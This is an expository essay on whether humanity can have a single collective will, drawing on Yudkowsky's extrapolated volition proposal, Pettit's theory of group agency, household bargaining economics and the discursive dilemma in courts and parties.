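# Whether humanity can have a single collective will

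## The dispute and the terms it turns on

A collective will, in the loosest sense, is something that a number of people want or decide together, as distinct from what each of them wants alone. People refer to one when they talk about what a family wants, what a company has decided or what a nation will not accept. In the eighteenth century, Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote of a "general will" in every legitimate political community, and philosophers have argued over the idea ever since. Lawyers, economists and some researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have joined them, because they too have to say what counts as the wish of many people at once. The dispute here is over whether humanity as a whole has a single will, which an institution or a machine could find out and serve.

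A sceptic has a short argument that it does not:

1. A will needs an agent, and the agent has to last. Something must hold the aim, act on it and still be there when the action has had its effect.
2. Human groups form, change their members and dissolve.
3. "Humanity" is not even a group of that kind. It is a classification, the name of a biological species, and a classification is not an agent.
4. So there is no single human will for anything to serve.

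The dispute in this form arose over a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would choose if people knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, announced his essay on the proposal under its first title, "Collective Volition", and the objection is to the word "collective".

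If humanity is only a classification and a will needs an agent, the sceptic's conclusion follows, whatever is true of choirs and companies. The further premise that groups dissolve answers the objection that people can turn a classification into a group, as the residents of a street do when they set up an association. The sceptic replies that whatever they set up will fall apart sooner or later.

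The worry about classifications also has a basis in history. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes reprisals during the partition of India. When some Muslims persecuted Hindus in one part of the country, Hindus elsewhere attacked other Muslims and justified it by the characteristics these Muslims shared with the persecutors. Muslims justified reprisals against Hindus in the same way. The attackers treated a classification as a single agent that had done wrong and could be punished for it. The same entry cites the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who in 1758 held living people accountable for Adam's sins because they and Adam belong to one collective, humanity. Anyone who speaks of a human will should be able to explain how they avoid treating a classification as an agent.

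### The reply

Defenders of the phrase "collective volition" reply that it refers to supra-individual dynamics and never meant a group mind. These dynamics are processes that exist only between people, such as argument, imitation and bargaining, and that change what each person wants. For example, two people who disagree about where to live might talk it over for a month without forming a third mind. But an observer who questioned each of them separately at the start could easily get the outcome wrong, because the observer would miss the arguments each had yet to hear from the other.

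In the retitled essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argues that a forecast of what a person would come to want should not picture them deciding "alone in a padded cell". People predictably interact, and social forces are part of what makes them kinder. He grants that such interaction is probably intractable for real-world prediction, but adds that a single individual's volition is no easier to predict. In *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, a message sent to the SL4 mailing list a few weeks later, Yudkowsky (2004) goes further, writing that the question is what humankind would decide and that the collective volition is not an external thing that a separate machine tries to satisfy. He views a single human being the same way, as a process that produces preferences.

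This reply has some force against the demand for an agent. A process needs participants but no owner, just as wheat has a market price although nobody decided on it. But a bank run is also a process between people. Each depositor hears that others are withdrawing their money and does the same, and the bank fails, which none of them wanted. If every outcome of interaction counted as a will, the bank's failure would be the depositors' will. So the defender needs a rule to distinguish processes whose results people would accept as their own from those that merely happen to them. Yudkowsky's essay has only the beginning of such a rule. He allows that some social forces may not be worth extrapolating, and he leaves that judgement to the extrapolated volition itself.

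In a mailing-list exchange of January 1999, Goddard (1999), in *The "Group-Entity" Illusion*, compared a collective with a black-and-white newspaper photograph. The same dots in any other order would not be that photograph, so the whole has something that the dots lack. In the same thread, T. O. Morrow (1999) thought that the existence of collectives was beside the point, and asked whether they are cohesive enough to have thoughts. Morrow reluctantly allowed that a club or a partnership might be, but said that whole societies do not behave like individuals at all. Goddard replied the next day that consciousness was a much deeper matter. Morrow's argument is stronger, because the arrangement of the dots is enough to make a photograph real but does not give it any desires.

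### Three senses of a collective will

The two sides are partly talking past each other, since "collective will" has at least three senses in ordinary speech.

When an office wants pizza for lunch, its will is a summary of what its members want. On the summative view, a group's will is never more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes an individualist view of this kind, on which collective intention reduces to an aggregate of individual brain states. A summary needs no lasting agent, but it does need a rule for combining preferences, and different rules can give different results even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose four of nine colleagues rank pizza first, soup second and curry last, three rank curry first, then soup, then pizza, and two rank soup first, then curry, then pizza. Pizza has the most first choices, but in head-to-head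 votes soup beats pizza five to four and curry six to three.

When a tenants' association decides to sue its landlord, it acts as a group agent, meaning a group organised so that it can form aims and judgements, act on them and correct inconsistencies among them. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), the philosopher Philip Pettit includes among the conditions for group agency an authorised spokesperson or a "constructed voice", and the ability to make and honour commitments. A tenant who voted against the lawsuit still belongs to an association that is suing, and anyone who wants to know what the association decided would read its minutes rather than poll its members.

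Four friends plan a holiday. One wants to go to Lisbon and another to Oslo, but by the end of the evening they have booked a cottage in Wales that none of them had thought of beforehand. Here the collective will is the outcome of a process. The friends began with only their differing wishes, and now there is something they want as a group, even though they have no formal organisation and may not intend to travel together again.

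The strength of the sceptic's argument depends on which of these is meant. It fails against summaries, because a summary exists once somebody has collected the wishes and chosen a rule for combining them, even for eight billion people who have never met. It is strong against the idea of humanity as a group agent, because nobody is authorised to speak for humanity as a whole and humanity has no way of binding itself. Its strength against processes is less clear. People across the world influence one another but never have a single conversation, so a defender who wants a single outcome has to appeal to the conversation they would have under imagined conditions.

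Yudkowsky uses more than one sense of a collective will. He wants the forecast to include people's interactions, which makes the will an outcome. In the same essay he also refers to the "statistical aggregate of humankind", which makes it a summary. Neither is a group mind, though his question about what humankind would decide sounds as if it were about an agent.

### Sets, groups and species

The premise that groups change their members and dissolve combines two objections. A set, in the mathematical sense, is defined entirely by its members, so replacing one member produces a different set. The passengers on a bus at 8:15 make up one set, and when somebody gets off at the next stop, those who remain make up another. Philosophers of group agency, including Pettit, distinguish sets from groups, which can stay the same while their members change. A choir founded in 1950 may have none of its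 founders left and still be the same choir. Turnover by itself therefore doesn't show that a group lacks a will.

Dissolution is more serious, but it affects a group's agency only from the day it happens. A jury that sits for two weeks, returns a verdict and never meets again has still reached a verdict. An agent has to last only as long as its aim requires, which may be a short time.

Humanity is hard to place here. The set of people now alive changes several times a second, with every birth and death. The species survives those changes, but so does any classification. "Left-handed people" keeps its meaning whoever is born, even if left-handers never do anything together. Some philosophers of biology hold that a species is an individual with a beginning and an end, which would give it a history but would not by itself give it a will. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry drew the distinction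 in 1922, in *Is There a Social Mind?*. A person can be part of a whole, such as the American nation, and also belong to a class, such as mankind. He thought that people who ask whether there is a social mind still disagree about whether a society belongs to the same class as its members.

There is a middle position between treating a group as a bare classification and treating it as an agent. *Collectivities without Intention* defends the view that people can form a collectivity without considering themselves to be one. On this account, political philosophers should care whether people are actually connected in a way that makes a case for deciding things together, and people influence one another far beyond the families and schools to which they see themselves as belonging. All the people who emit carbon dioxide are a plausible example. They are a non-agentive group, with no shared procedure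 for deciding anything, yet together they change the climate they all live in. If this is right, the sceptic who calls such a group "only a classification" dismisses it too quickly. But the group does not necessarily have a will, because its members may have reason to set up a procedure for deciding together and never do so.

### What "coherent" asks for

Someone who calls the idea of one human will incoherent may mean that the notion makes no sense, like "the largest whole number", that the will contradicts itself at a given moment, or that it changes over time. One of these can be true without the others. For example, Dublin's weather changes by the hour, but the notion of Dublin's weather still makes sense.

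A group's preferences at one time can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose Ann prefers a film to a walk and a walk to a museum. Ben's order is walk, museum, film, and Carla's is museum, film, walk. By two votes to one, they prefer the film to the walk, the walk to the museum, and the museum to the film, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Yudkowsky points out in his message to SL4 that, in the original mathematics of expected utility, theorists deduce wanting from deciding, and that the deduction works only for decisions that obey certain consistency axioms. Ann, Ben and Carla will do something with their afternoon, and in that sense they will decide, but the decision won't be based on a majority ranking of what they want.

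The sceptic's remarks about groups forming and dissolving bear on stability over time, while the conclusion denies that there is any human will at all. That is a gap in the argument. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, pressed a more careful doubt. A prediction of what people will come to want is really a probability distribution over possible futures, and there may be no single collective volition that holds across the whole range. This does not make the notion meaningless. It means that the question may have no single answer, and Yudkowsky had conceded as much the year before, when he allowed that humanity might turn out not to "want" anything in his sense. (The "coherent" in the title of his essay is a further use again: it refers to agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes.)

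### Whether a single person does any better

The demand for a lasting agent looks weaker when applied to an individual. A man of sixty may share few opinions with his twenty-year-old self, and he may want both to keep drinking tonight and to wake with a clear head. Yudkowsky holds that any human being is inconsistent under reflection, since we all have parts of ourselves that we would change if we could. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, went further and took the self to be a bundle of perceptions in constant flux, which he likened to a republic whose members keep changing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a corollary from this view that Hume did not notice: an individual can be morally accountable in much the same sense as a collective.

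If a will required an agent free of change and inner conflict, the sceptic's argument would rule out individual wills as well as collective ones. It is more sensible to require only enough continuity and order. Both are matters of degree, and a well-run company may have more of them than some individuals do.

The comparison applies much less well to humanity. A person has one body, so their conflicting wishes have to end in a single course of action. Someone wavering between Detroit and Salt Lake City, to use an example from Yudkowsky's essay, will still wake up tomorrow in one place. A company settles on a course of action through its charter and board. Eight billion people don't have to settle on one, and they do incompatible things at the same time.

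A man who leaves a bottle half full bears the loss tonight, and he is also the one who has a clear head in the morning. When a majority's wish prevails over a minority's, some people get the benefit and others bear the loss, and calling the result a single will makes this easy to overlook. Households are somewhere in between. Their members often share money and have to end up with one car or none, but the person who gave way over the car may not be the one who drives it.

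## Whether families spend as if they had one will

Couples have to make some spending decisions together, such as what rent to pay or which car to buy. Economists have used household surveys, which record the results, to ask whether a family behaves like a single decision-maker. The theory of consumer demand describes an individual, but Browning and Chiappori (*Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, 1998) point out that researchers usually apply it to households with more than one member too. If families did behave like individuals, each would be a small collective will that researchers could study through its spending.

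### One set of preferences for the whole family

Under the unitary model, a family maximises one utility function (a numerical ranking of everything it could buy) within one budget. Economists have two main explanations of how several people could behave this way. In 1956 Paul Samuelson supposed that family members agree on how much each person's needs count and divide the money accordingly. Gary Becker's later explanation doesn't require agreement. It assumes that the family has a head who cares about the others and has enough money to give them gifts, and the head's preferences become the family's.

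Suppose a husband has £80 and his wife £20, and he would like her to have £40, so he gives her £20. If the government then moves £10 of his income to her, he gives her only £10 and she still ends up with £40. He can offset the transfer only by reducing his gift. If the government moves £30 instead, she has £50, so he gives her nothing, but he cannot take back the extra £10.

Both explanations imply that what a family buys depends on its total income and not on which member receives it. Economists call this income pooling. In Becker's version, it holds only as long as the gifts continue. Income pooling in this sense differs from having a joint bank account, because a couple can share an account and still disagree about how to spend the money. *What's Mine Is Ours?* uses "pooling" in the everyday sense of putting incomes together, and reports that American cohabiting couples with children,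 and married couples with stepchildren at home, are less likely to do so.

The test is hard to run using wages. If a wife's wage rises, an hour spent cooking costs the couple more in lost pay, so even a unitary family might buy more takeaway meals. Researchers have therefore concentrated on income that nobody has to work for, such as benefits and dividends. The economist Robert Pollak thinks such income has received more attention than its importance in family budgets warrants because it is so useful for testing the unitary model.

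### Two people and a weight

The main rival is the collective model, which Pierre-André Chiappori developed from 1988. It makes no assumption about whether a couple argue, take turns or defer to whoever shouts loudest. It assumes only that the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other use of the money would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Under standard mathematical conditions, a couple who reach such an outcome are maximising

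m·U_A + (1 − m)·U_B

where U_A and U_B are the two partners' utilities and m is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight may depend on wages, on who receives which income and on the law.

For example, suppose A and B have £100 to divide, and each partner's utility is the logarithm of what he or she spends. They choose A's share, x pounds, to maximise m·ln(x) + (1 − m)·ln(100 − x). An extra pound for A adds m/x to the first term and takes (1 − m)/(100 − x) from the second. At the best division these are equal, which gives x = 100m. If m is 0.6, A spends £60.

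If some income moves from A to B without changing the total, and m stays at 0.6, A still spends £60 and the couple pass the pooling test. The unitary model is the special case in which the weight m is fixed. If the move instead gives B more say and m falls to 0.5, A's spending falls to £50, although neither partner's tastes have changed and neither division wastes money. The couple still act at each moment as if they were maximising a single quantity, but the change in m changes that quantity.

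The collective model would be of little use if any behaviour at all were compatible with it. Browning and Chiappori worked out what it rules out, using the way purchases respond to prices. For an individual who has been compensated for the loss of purchasing power, a penny on the price of tea changes purchases of coffee by exactly as much as a penny on the price of coffee changes purchases of tea. Economists call this Slutsky symmetry. It can fail for a couple, because a price change may also shift the weight. If S is the table of all these compensated price effects, the condition for a couple is

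S = Σ + u·vᵀ

Here Σ is a symmetric table like the one an individual would have, u lists how purchases of each good respond to a change in the weight, and v lists how the weight responds to each price. Because a couple has only one weight, every departure from symmetry must follow the single pattern in u. A couple whose purchases departed from symmetry in several unrelated ways would violate the model.

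Browning and Chiappori tested these conditions on Canadian surveys of household spending. The purchases of people living alone were consistent with symmetry, while those of couples were not. Couples also failed the income-pooling test, but they did not violate the looser conditions of the collective model. The comparison with single people is the most persuasive part of the design, because if the equations described everyone's spending badly, single people should have failed too. The couples' success on the collective test is weaker evidence, since looser conditions are easier to meet.

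There is also evidence that households are not always efficient. In the 1990s Christopher Udry studied farming households in Burkina Faso and found that plots cultivated by women received much less labour and other inputs than otherwise similar plots cultivated by men. Such a household could have grown more by moving some of these to the wife's land.

### When mothers received the money

The best-known test of pooling used a change in British policy. In the late 1970s the government replaced tax allowances for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a cash benefit paid to mothers. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) treated the change as a natural experiment, since no family had chosen it. The study used the Family Expenditure Survey and looked mainly at clothing, one of the few purchases where a researcher can tell who in the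 family benefits. A unitary family should have kept spending as before, but after the change families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's.

The benefit went to every family with children, which weakens the result because there were no unaffected parents to compare them with. Hotchkiss (2005), in a paper also called *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, reproduced the result and then looked at couples without children, whom the policy did not affect. They too had begun to spend relatively more on women's clothing. Perhaps women's clothes were taking a larger share of everyone's budget in those years. Hotchkiss tried other explanations and concluded that the evidence could not rule out either bargaining or pooling.

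Jennifer Ward-Batts answered Hotchkiss in 2008 by looking at more kinds of goods. According to Fisher's *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption* (2014), she found that families spent more of their income on toys, pocket money and meals out, and less on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff. She did not find similar shifts among childless couples. A trend in women's fashion would not explain higher spending on toys or lower spending on pipe tobacco, so this is a good reply to Hotchkiss, though the clothing result on its own remains doubtful.

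A second British reform allowed a cleaner test. Before April 2003, low-paid couples with children could claim a tax credit that usually arrived with the man's wages. In November 2002 the average award was about £81 a week, when the main earner in a recipient couple made about £201 before tax. The government then split the credit in two and paid the part for children to the main carer, while the total a family could claim changed little. By October 2003, 87 per cent of the child payments to couples were going to women.

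In the published version of the same paper, Fisher (2015) compared couples in which the man's pay was in the bottom quarter with couples in the middle half, who were less likely to qualify. He assumed that, without the reform, spending in the two groups would have changed by the same proportion. Low-income families spent more on toys, games and musical instruments and less on gambling and maintenance payments, which Fisher takes to be mostly for the man's children from an earlier relationship. When he repeated the analysis with invented reforms, none of them had a statistically significant effect.

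But the effects were modest. As Fisher notes, there was no effect on broad spending categories, and anyone who tests many separate items will find a few changes by chance. The placebo results make chance a less likely explanation, and the 2003 families at least had a comparison group. Together with the findings on Canadian couples and Ward-Batts's findings on toys and tobacco, the study makes it fairly likely that who receives the money affects what a family buys.

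More recently, researchers have tried to measure how much each partner gets. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) estimates the share of adult spending that goes to women inside British households. Surveys record most spending for the household as a whole, so researchers again turn to clothing. If they know how a woman's spending on clothes rises with her own budget, they can estimate her budget from what she spends on clothes, and then do the same for men. This requires assumptions about how tastes in clothes vary. People also buy clothes irregularly, and in Fisher's sample 62 per cent of households reported no weekly spending on men's clothing. The method is therefore better suited to estimating averages over many households than to finding out who prevails in a particular one.

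### Pooling without a single will

Some evidence favours pooling. Fisher cites Braido and colleagues, who found it in Brazil, and contrasts their finding with studies from South Africa, Côte d'Ivoire and Mexico in which children benefited when women's bargaining position improved. Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt also argue, on theoretical grounds, that paying mothers should stop making a difference as men and women become more equal. If they are right, a result from Britain in the 1970s may not apply to couples today.

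But a family could pass the pooling test without having a single will. Suppose A has £60 and B has £40, and both pay towards the heating because both are cold. A puts in £30 and B puts in £20, which leaves A £30 and B £20 to spend privately. The government then moves £10 from A to B. A pays £10 less towards the heating and B pays £10 more, so the room is as warm as before and each has the same amount left to spend. The couple have pooled their incomes in the economist's sense without agreeing on anything, and they may well be underheating the room, because each leaves some of the cost to the other.

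Failing this test is evidence against the simple unitary model, but a family can pass without having one will. It may instead have a fixed bargain between two people, or two people who each pay part of the same bill. So the Brazilian result does not show that Brazilian families have a common will. As for the argument about growing equality, Fisher considers the 2003 results inconsistent with the idea that paying mothers becomes ineffective as economies develop, since Britain by then had far more women in work and a smaller pay gap than in the 1970s.

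### What divorce does to couples who stay together

The sceptic assumed that groups form and dissolve, and that a will needs something more lasting. In economic models of the family, the possibility of dissolution affects the family long before anyone leaves. Early bargaining models treat divorce as what each partner falls back on if they fail to agree. The partners then divide whatever they gain by staying together.

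Suppose again that a couple have £100 between them. If they divorced, A would have £40, B would have £20, and the other £40 would go on a second rent and lawyers, so staying together saves them £40. If they split that saving equally, A gets £60 and B gets £40. Parliament then passes a law under which a court would divide the property evenly, so each would leave with £30. The saving is still £40, but each now gets £50 within the marriage, even though they have not divorced and may never have discussed it. In the collective model, m has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5.

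Fisher cites a study by Betsey Stevenson (2007) that found that laws on dividing marital property affect whether newlyweds own their home. This finding fits the bargaining account, because a house is worth less to someone who might lose it in a divorce. But it does not directly show that one partner's weight in the couple's decisions has changed, since a couple who agreed about everything might also hesitate to buy a house that a court could later divide.

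Fisher reasoned that a man who thinks the relationship might end has reason to prefer a holiday, which he enjoys at once, to a new kitchen that he may not be there to use. In the 2014 version of the study, spending on the home rose after the reform and spending on holidays fell. This is what we would expect if women had gained influence and men were more worried about losing the benefit of the kitchen, although the reform might have changed home spending for other reasons.

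But divorce cannot be the whole explanation. Changing which parent receives a benefit during the marriage need not alter what either would have after a divorce, because the parent who keeps the children would probably receive it then anyway. Other bargaining models therefore use a fallback in which the partners stay together but stop cooperating, and each pays for what he or she cares about. Who receives the benefit then matters straight away, which makes the British results easier to understand.

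### Whether couples keep to their bargain

A couple could protect themselves against all this by agreeing on a weight at the start and sticking to it. They would then have something close to Samuelson's consensus, and the family would have a fixed will for as long as it lasted. Mazzocco's *Household Intertemporal Behaviour* (2007) tests whether couples manage this.

Mazzocco compared two models in which the partners have their own preferences. In one, they commit to a plan that is efficient over the whole marriage. In the other, they cooperate but cannot bind themselves to a plan. Suppose a wife is promoted after ten years and could now live comfortably alone. With commitment, the promotion makes the couple richer but doesn't change how much weight each partner's preferences get in their decisions. Without commitment, she can ask for better terms, and her husband has reason to accept them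 if she would otherwise leave. News about the partners' prospects then affects the weights as well as the budget, which should change how the household's spending moves from one year to the next. Mazzocco tested this on American household spending data and rejected the model with commitment.

The result means that economists cannot generally treat the bargain a couple made when they married as the family's will from then on. Even without commitment, though, partners may keep the same terms through pay rises until one of them would be better off leaving.

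A couple can appear to change its mind even when neither member does. Suppose A and B can take a trip now that is worth 10 to each of them, or wait a year for one worth 13. Each year of delay cuts a trip's value by 10 per cent for A and by 50 per cent for B, so A always prefers the later trip and B the earlier one. If their preferences count equally, they value the later trip at 70 per cent of 13, which is 9.1, so they go now. But if the same two trips are five and six years away, they prefer to wait. The earlier trip scores about 3.1 and the later one about 3.6, because B hardly cares about anything so far off and A's preference prevails. Five years later, the earlier trip is immediate and B values it as much as A does. If they still give each other equal weight, they drop the plan and go at once.

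*Consume now or later?* examines whether differences in patience between household members could account for inconsistent choices in household spending data. Allowing limited differences could explain the choices of 98.4 per cent of the sample, without assuming that any individual's attitude to time had changed. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the study followed households over a short period, and a flexible model will fit most households when there are few choices to explain. The result does show that a family's inconsistency over time does not imply that any of its members is inconsistent.

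These findings support part of the sceptic's case. A family can act efficiently without having a fixed will, because the weight given to each member's preferences changes with pay, law and the prospects of leaving. But the findings don't support the claim that a temporary group has nothing that could be called a will. Given the weights at a particular time, there is a definite answer to what an efficient couple would do with another £100.

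An outsider can find it hard to serve the family's will. The British government had to pay child benefit to somebody. Families would spend differently depending on whether it paid fathers or mothers, and either pattern of spending could be efficient. A minister who asked which pattern families really wanted would have had no neutral way to weigh the parents' wishes against each other, because the payment itself helped to determine how much each parent's wishes counted.

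## How courts and companies keep a view while their members change

Courts and companies have written rules about who votes on what, and they keep records of the results. An outsider can therefore check whether a court or company holds a consistent view and whether that view outlasts the people who formed it. A consistent view is harder to achieve than a lasting one, even when every member reasons perfectly.

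### Three judges and two questions

Suppose a woman sues a company over an injury. The court must hold the company liable if and only if the company owed her a duty of care and its negligence caused her injury. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines three judges who reach the following findings.

| | Did negligence cause the injury? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the company liable? |
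|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly to his or her own findings. Yet the court holds, by two votes to one on each question, that negligence caused the injury, that the company owed a duty of care, and that the company is not liable. A different pair of judges makes up each majority. A and C agree about the cause, B and C agree about the duty, and A and B vote against liability because each accepts only one of those two findings.

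The American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem, which lawyers call the doctrinal paradox. It also arises when either of two grounds would be enough. Suppose a court must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced the accused to confess. One judge finds only the inadmissible evidence, another finds only the forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, even though a majority rejects each ground.

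If the judges in the injury case voted only on liability, which is a conclusion-based procedure, the company would win. Under a premise-based procedure, they would vote separately on the cause and the duty, then apply the law to the results, and the company would have to pay.

Courts usually vote on the conclusion, according to Pettit. The advantage is that nobody has to pay damages when most of the judges reject liability. But judges A and B reject liability for different reasons, and a majority of the court rejects each of those reasons. So a lawyer who reads the ruling to advise her next client learns who won, but little about what the court thinks.

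The premise-based procedure produces reasons that a majority accepts and that a later court can apply. Its weakness is that a judge can gain by voting insincerely. If A cares most about the result, A can vote against causation even while believing that the company caused the harm. Causation then fails by two votes to one, and the company is not held liable, as A thinks it should not be. A has no reason to do this if the judges vote only on liability. Agreed reasons are probably more useful to a court that will hear similar cases for years than to a jury that decides one case.

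### Why a better voting rule does not help

Any group that has to answer connected questions faces this problem, and Pettit calls this general form the discursive dilemma. The group can follow its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its answers consistent and risk overruling its members on some of them.

One might hope that a cleverer rule than majority voting would avoid the choice. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that no rule does so if it has to meet some apparently modest conditions. Suppose two or more people must judge two independent claims, and also whether both claims are true together. Each person answers every question, never contradicts himself or herself, and accepts whatever follows from the answers. The conditions on a rule for turning their answers into the group's are these:

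- It works for every possible combination of such answers (universal domain).
- It takes no account of who gave which answer, so two members could swap all their answers without changing the result (anonymity).
- It treats all the questions alike. The group's answer to each depends only on the members' answers to that question, and two claims with the same supporters get the same result (systematicity).
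- The group's own answers are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

The proof is short and mostly follows from the example of the three judges. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the court's verdict on a statement depends only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept the claim about the cause, two accept the claim about the duty, and two accept that the claims are not both true. The court must therefore accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has not accepted "not both", so to be complete it must accept "both". But "both" implies the claim about the cause, which it has not accepted.

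The same proof works for any larger odd number of people. If the extra people are added in pairs, with one person in each pair accepting both claims and the other rejecting both, the three totals stay equal. For an even number, it is enough for half the group to accept "both" and half "not both". The rule then has to treat a claim and its denial the same way.

This result, which is related to Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about combining rankings, rules out two-thirds majorities and unanimity as well as simple majorities. But groups do reach consistent decisions, and List and Pettit describe what those groups give up to do it.

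Majority answers can be consistent when members' opinions vary only in limited ways. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so its answers are consistent because that person's are. Discussion may bring a group into such an order, but it isn't guaranteed to.

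Many companies give up anonymity. Their directors have authority to resolve contradictions regardless of what the shareholders think about each question, though the shareholders can revolt if they dislike the outcome. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because members vote on some questions and deduce the answers to the rest. In a court, legal doctrine determines which questions are put to a vote. In other groups, members may disagree about which questions are premises and which are conclusions.

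A group can also require more support for an answer and accept that it will sometimes have no answer. With three questions, it could adopt an answer only if more than two-thirds of its members agree. Fewer than a third then disagree with each adopted answer, so at least one member must agree with all of them. Since that member's views are consistent, the group's answers are too. Under this rule, the three judges would need to be unanimous, and they would decide nothing in the injury case.

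Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit themselves describe it as demanding. A court has good reason to treat liability differently from causation, because liability depends on causation. So the theorem shows that a group's views cannot always match its members' views question by question, but it leaves room for groups to hold consistent views.

### A party that votes in March, June and September

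Most groups do not answer connected questions on the same day. Pettit describes a political party that votes in March on whether to raise taxes, in June on whether to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to spend more on everything else. Its three members have these opinions:

| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more on other things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No, spend less |
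| B | No | No, spend less | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Assuming nobody wants the government to borrow more, each member's plan is consistent. A would pay for more defence by cutting other spending, B would pay for more of other spending by cutting defence, and C would raise taxes to pay for both. The majority's views are inconsistent when combined. The party ruled out higher taxes in March and promised more for defence in June, so in September it can keep to both decisions only by refusing to increase other spending, which B and C both want to increase. To stand by its past decisions, the party therefore has to adopt a judgement that most of its members reject.

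The party's programme also depends on the order in which it votes on the issues, even if its members' opinions stay the same. In the example, it ends up with A's plan. If it had voted on other spending in June and left defence until September, it would have had to cut defence, which is B's plan. If it had left taxes until last, it would have had to raise them, which only C wants.

Pettit argues that the party must nonetheless stand by its votes. If it announces policies that it can't carry out together, it cannot claim to be pursuing a purpose, and voters will treat it as a "laughing-stock". If it drops an old pledge whenever a new vote conflicts with it, nobody can rely on its promises. He allows that a group may sometimes revoke a decision, or even live with a contradiction. This concession matters because voters often forgive a party whose budget doesn't add up. Companies and courts are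 under more pressure to be consistent, because creditors can sue a company and the losing side in a case can quote the court's earlier rulings.

The gap between a group and its members is even wider in another of Pettit's examples. Three workers own a firm and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They have agreed to do so if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has the support of two workers, so under a premise-based procedure the chair can announce that the firm intends to give up the rise, although no member intends it at that moment.

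Three owners who all opposed a pay sacrifice would probably vote again on how serious the danger is. *Five elements of group agency* describes a procedure that allows for this. The members take a trial vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against their earlier votes. If there is a conflict, they discuss whether to give up the new vote or an old one. Unless somebody changes their mind, though, the group will still end up with at least one answer that a majority rejects.

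### What makes a group an agent

Many groups act together without being group agents. Suppose some people on a beach see a child drowning and form a human chain to pull her out. *Five elements of group agency* asks what this group would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a cliff. The way the group is organised doesn't settle this. It would for a lifeguard service, which has a standing purpose and procedures for pursuing it in different circumstances. Pettit argues that a group must have this flexibility to be an agent.

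The members must also knowingly go along with what the group requires of them, though not necessarily willingly. A worker who takes a job to avoid starving still helps to make up the company. People can therefore belong to a group agent without caring about its aims.

Members also need a spokesperson or constructed voice to follow, and trial votes can supply one. When an authorised spokesperson states a view on a company's behalf, the statement makes it the company's view rather than reporting one the company already had, as a registrar's words make two people married. A company therefore cannot excuse a broken undertaking by claiming that it misread its own mind. It can also promise not to change its mind, as it does when it signs a contract. Pettit makes this capacity for contract and commitment central to *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014), arguing that group agents have it just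 as individual people do.

An opinion poll has no such consequences. It may find that the public wants lower taxes, more spending on defence and more spending on everything else. Pettit points out that we have no grounds to criticise the public as a body for this, because each person's views may be consistent and nobody has undertaken to make the combined views consistent. We can, however, criticise a party that adopts all three policies.

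The American philosopher Peter French had given a more legal account in 1979. He held that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart showing who may decide what and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's own. The rules cover procedure, such as how the board must vote, and the corporation's basic policies. If the directors of a brewery vote at a board meeting to buy a rival, the brewery has decided to buy it, but the same agreement between them at a barbecue would not count as the brewery's decision. French's account explains how the acts of individuals come to count as the company's, and Pettit adds that the resulting decisions must be consistent with one another over time.

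Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such a group could begin. On Pettit's account, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but undertaking something seems to require an agent that already exists. One possible solution is that founding an association is a joint action like that of the people on the beach, who acted together without being a group agent. Each founder agrees to a set of rules, knowing that the others are agreeing too, and the association can decide things only once the rules are in place.

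### What survives a change of members, and what doesn't

A judgement belongs to a group agent because the group's procedure produced it and has not withdrawn it. No particular member has to hold the judgement, so it can remain after the members who made it leave. Every justice who decided *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954 left the United States Supreme Court decades ago, but the Court still stands by the ruling that states may not segregate public schools by race. The Court can also use its procedure to change its view, as it did in *Brown* when it refused to apply to schools a doctrine that earlier justices had accepted in 1896.

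A group needs more than a record to keep a view. *Five elements of group agency* requires that a group be disposed to update its attitudes as circumstances change, and that it keep this disposition when its members change. Newcomers must therefore enter under the group's rules and take up its business. If a whole board resigns and the shareholders elect another, the new directors have to deal with the company's existing contracts and debts. Strangers who broke into the offices and used the company's letterhead could not commit it to anything, however faithfully they followed its old strategy.

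The rules also determine whether a group survives a change of members. Under Britain's Partnership Act of 1890, an ordinary partnership ends when a partner dies, unless the partners have agreed otherwise. A limited company continues after an owner dies, even if it has as many owners as the partnership and does the same work.

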